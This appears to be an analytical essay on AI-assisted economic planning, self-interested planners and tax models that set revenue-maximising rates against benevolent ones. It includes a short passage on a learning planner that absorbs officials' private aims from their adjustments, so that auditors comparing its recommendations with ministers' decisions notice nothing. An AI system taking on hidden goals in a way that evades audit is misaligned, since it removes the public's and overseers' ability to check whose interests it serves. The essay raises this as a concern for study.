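Mises set aside planners' motives by assuming they were benevolent. He wrote that even angels with only human reason could not run a socialist economy, and that if socialists could calculate, they could succeed without any change in people's morals.

Crampton and Farrant argue in *Relaxing Benevolence* that to reproduce what a market would do, a planner has to know how much each person would pay for each good and the lowest wage they would accept for each job. A self-interested planner could use this knowledge to charge people the most they would pay and offer them the lowest wages they would accept. The economy would make the right goods efficiently, but the planner would take nearly all the benefit, like Arrow's monopoly utility once it can identify each customer.

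Crampton and Farrant conclude that people ruled by a self-interested planner are better off if the planner cannot calculate. They also expect better calculation to attract worse planners, since control of an efficient system is worth more to someone who wants to exploit it. Their conclusion seems too simple, because bad calculation also destroys wealth. Even an exploiter needs people to be fit for work, but may starve them by mistake if badly informed.

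A ruler can also starve people deliberately. In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu gave the example of the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He argued that Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible. Even if AI could do all the computing that markets do, which Acemoglu considers "a very big if", he would still see putting so much power in one authority as a major worry.

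The famine shows that good information does not protect people from a ruler who wants to harm them. It is weaker evidence about a democracy, whose planners would at first have to answer to voters and courts. Gmeiner and Harper doubt that these checks would last, because comprehensive planning requires strong coercive powers and fast decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the political danger depends less on centralisation than on whether those in charge are accountable. Acemoglu also worries about private power, because companies such as Google and Microsoft centralise information too. He would use regulation to keep decisions dispersed, although opponents of regulation have usually been the ones to cite Hayek.

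Gmeiner and Harper take a more favourable view of the technology than Boettke and Candela do. They think AI seriously undermines the arguments of Mises and Hayek, but that unreliable data would still cause serious errors and that nobody could identify the best use of a resource without market prices. They still reject AI planning, mainly because of the people involved, and write that AI makes socialism "more of a public choice issue than an economic calculation issue".

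They worry that politicians would choose the goals but would have to rely on programmers to turn those goals into code and explain what the code did. They also worry that factory managers might report false figures to get more materials or keep unnecessary staff, much as some American drivers put mannequins in the passenger seat to use carpool lanes. With little private enterprise left, falsifying data might become the main way to get ahead.

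The system could also pick up officials' private aims. Gmeiner and Harper expect officials to adjust its recommendations, and a learning system to infer from the adjustments what they "really want". If a minister always softens proposed cuts in one region, the system may start recommending smaller cuts there. An auditor who later compared its recommendations with the minister's decisions would then find nothing unusual.

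Supporters of planning have addressed incentives. Boettke and Candela, in *Problem with Technosocialism*, quote Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell writing in 1993 that a planned economy needs "the right measures and incentives" for people to supply accurate information. Dapprich and Greenwood suggest rewarding innovation and good management with extra consumer goods, and expect questions of motive to matter more as computers improve. These remarks are mostly about the people who work under the plan and report to it, with much less attention to what would keep the planners honest.

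### Simulated planners

Simulations usually assume whose interests the planner serves. In 2022 Stephan Zheng and colleagues published the AI Economist, an early experiment in which a handful of simulated people gathered materials, traded and built houses while an AI planner set their tax rates. The planner and the simulated people both learned by trial and error, and some of the people learned to shift income between tax periods to pay less tax. The planner's tax rates outperformed standard alternatives at balancing equality against productivity, which Zheng and colleagues had set as its only goal. Someone could presumably use the same method to train a planner to maximise a ruler's revenue.

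*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, June 2026) is a benchmark that compares a planner with two markets in much larger artificial economies, with 150 sectors. The planner estimates what people want, with an average error of about 3%, and then works out how much each sector must produce, including what the sectors themselves use up. For example, if making steel consumes a fifth of all steel output, delivering 80 tonnes to customers requires producing 100. In the markets, 140 firms respond to prices over ten rounds, and one of the markets has stronger protection against shocks.

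A scoring program then adds up eleven kinds of loss, including shortages, inequality, corruption and violations of rights. Lower scores are better.

| Measure | Planner | Ordinary market | Market with more protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss in ten economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Average loss in five further economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Unmet demand for essentials in a simulated fuel crisis | 8% | 78% | 67% |

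The planner won in every economy, including 100 more that Fernández Salguero generated as an extra test. But Fernández Salguero also explains how the design favoured it:

- The program assigned firms to sectors at random, which left 61 of the 150 sectors (40.7%) without a firm in a typical economy. No firm could move into an empty sector, whereas the planner supplied all of them.
- Only the planner used the table showing which inputs each sector needs. Market firms did not have to buy inputs at all, which helped them in one way, but they also could not coordinate to prevent bottlenecks.
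- A built-in rule told the planner to meet at least 94% of demand for essentials where capacity allowed, and the scoring program gave extra weight to shortages of essentials. The markets had no equivalent, such as emergency reserves.
- The code fixed the planner's rights violations at zero. A search for conditions in which the planner would do badly included a penalty for violating rights, but the planner could never incur it.

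Fernández Salguero concludes that the results verify the software but do not establish that planning is better. Giving every sector a firm and letting new firms enter would make the comparison fairer, but would not test the incentive objection. The model treats corruption as an outside pressure whose strength the program sets, so nobody in the simulated government decides to steal. Similarly, an experiment on reporting penalised citizens who exaggerated their needs and caught 91% of the exaggerations, but gave the planner no opportunity to lie.

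### A ruler who wants revenue

In *The Power to Tax* (1980), Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan modelled government as a Leviathan that taxes to raise as much money as possible. They were planning for the worst case and did not believe every government behaves this way.

A simple version needs only one fact about taxpayers, which is how much less they earn when they keep less of their income. Economists measure this with an elasticity, e. If e is 0.5, people who keep 1% less of each dollar earn about 0.5% less. When the tax rate is t, someone who would earn 100 without tax earns 100(1 − t)^e, and the ruler collects t times that amount. A higher rate takes more of each dollar but leaves fewer dollars to tax. Revenue peaks at

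t = 1 ÷ (1 + e)

which is 67% when e is 0.5.

A planner who cares about taxpayers will stop earlier. Suppose the planner counts a dollar in a taxpayer's pocket as worth a fraction g of a dollar of public spending. The best rate is then

t = (1 − g) ÷ (1 − g + e)

If g is one half, the rate is 50%. If g is zero, the formula becomes Leviathan's. The two rulers could therefore use the same software and data and differ only in the value of g, which no one but the programmers sees.

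The difference matters much more to the taxpayer than to the government. At a 50% tax rate, someone who would earn 100 without tax earns 70.7, and the government and the taxpayer get 35.4 each. At 67%, the same person earns 57.7. The government gets 38.5, only 3.1 more, and the taxpayer keeps 19.2.

### Better predictions, larger takings

Suppose the ruler can tell two kinds of taxpayer apart. Salaried staff have an elasticity of 0.25, because they can't easily change their hours, and freelancers have an elasticity of 1. Leviathan's revenue-maximizing rates are 80% for the staff and 50% for the freelancers. A ruler who couldn't tell them apart would charge everyone about 68%.

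The table covers one person of each kind, both of whom would earn 100 without tax. The last column shows their combined income after tax, minus the money value of their effort.

| What the ruler may do | Salaried rate | Freelance rate | Revenue | Left for taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge one rate | 68% | 68% | 72.9 | 24.6 |
| Charge each group its own rate | 80% | 50% | 78.5 | 23.2 |
| Charge each person a fixed sum, using perfect knowledge | none | none | 130 | almost 0 |
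| Charge one rate of at most 50% | 50% | 50% | 67.0 | 46.1 |

When the ruler can tell the groups apart, revenue rises by 5.6 and the taxpayers lose 1.4 in total. The freelancer is better off, but the salaried worker loses almost half of what they had left. The third row shows Crampton and Farrant's planner, a ruler who knows exactly how much each person values working. This ruler can charge each person a fixed sum just small enough that they still choose to work. Because the charge does not rise with earnings, nobody works less, and the economy produces as much as it would without any tax, but the ruler takes all the gain.

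Real rulers face limits that this model leaves out, including elections, emigration and tax evasion. But a ruler who expects to lose power soon may charge more than the formula gives, because people need time to change jobs or move away, and most of the income will be lost after the ruler has left.

### General rules and their cost

The obvious check is to forbid individually tailored treatment. Under a general rule, the same published schedule applies to everyone, and a person's tax or benefit depends only on a few facts that they can verify. In the example, a rule requiring a single rate protects taxpayers more as the ruler's predictions improve. It leaves them with 24.6, whereas without it they would keep 23.2 if the ruler could only tell two groups apart and almost nothing if the ruler had perfect knowledge.

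A single tax rate can still be very high. In the model, capping it at 50% nearly doubles what taxpayers have left and reduces the ruler's revenue by only about 8%. This suggests that a constitution should limit the tax rate as well as require equal treatment.

The single-rate rule gives a worse result if the planner is honest. The planner who values a taxpayer's dollar at half a public dollar would like to charge salaried staff 67% and freelancers 33%. With only one rate, that planner would choose about 48%, and the result would be about 4% worse by the planner's own measure. Better prediction also increases this loss, because the planner could otherwise set separate rates more precisely. In Togo, for example, paying everyone in the poorest prefectures would have missed an additional one in twelve or so of the poorest people, compared with ranking individuals by their phone records, but any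 villager could have checked the method.

Machine learning makes it harder to decide what counts as general. A model that predicts each person's elasticity from a thousand details applies the same formula to everybody, yet it can give every taxpayer a different rate. A generality rule would therefore have to limit the number of categories and the kinds of data, as well as require one formula. A practical test is whether people can work out their own tax from the published schedule. Even then, the rule would not stop officials from falsifying the data. Colombia's poverty score applied one formula to every urban household, and officials got round it by making up the answers.

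General rules also limit how much a government can plan. It can set tax rates by general rule, as the AI Economist did for income brackets. It could probably set shadow prices that way too, if every factory paid the same price for a tonne of steel. But a comprehensive plan has to treat factories individually, because it specifies which materials each one gets and what each one makes. A country that relied on general rules to protect itself from a self-interested planner would have to leave those decisions to the factories.
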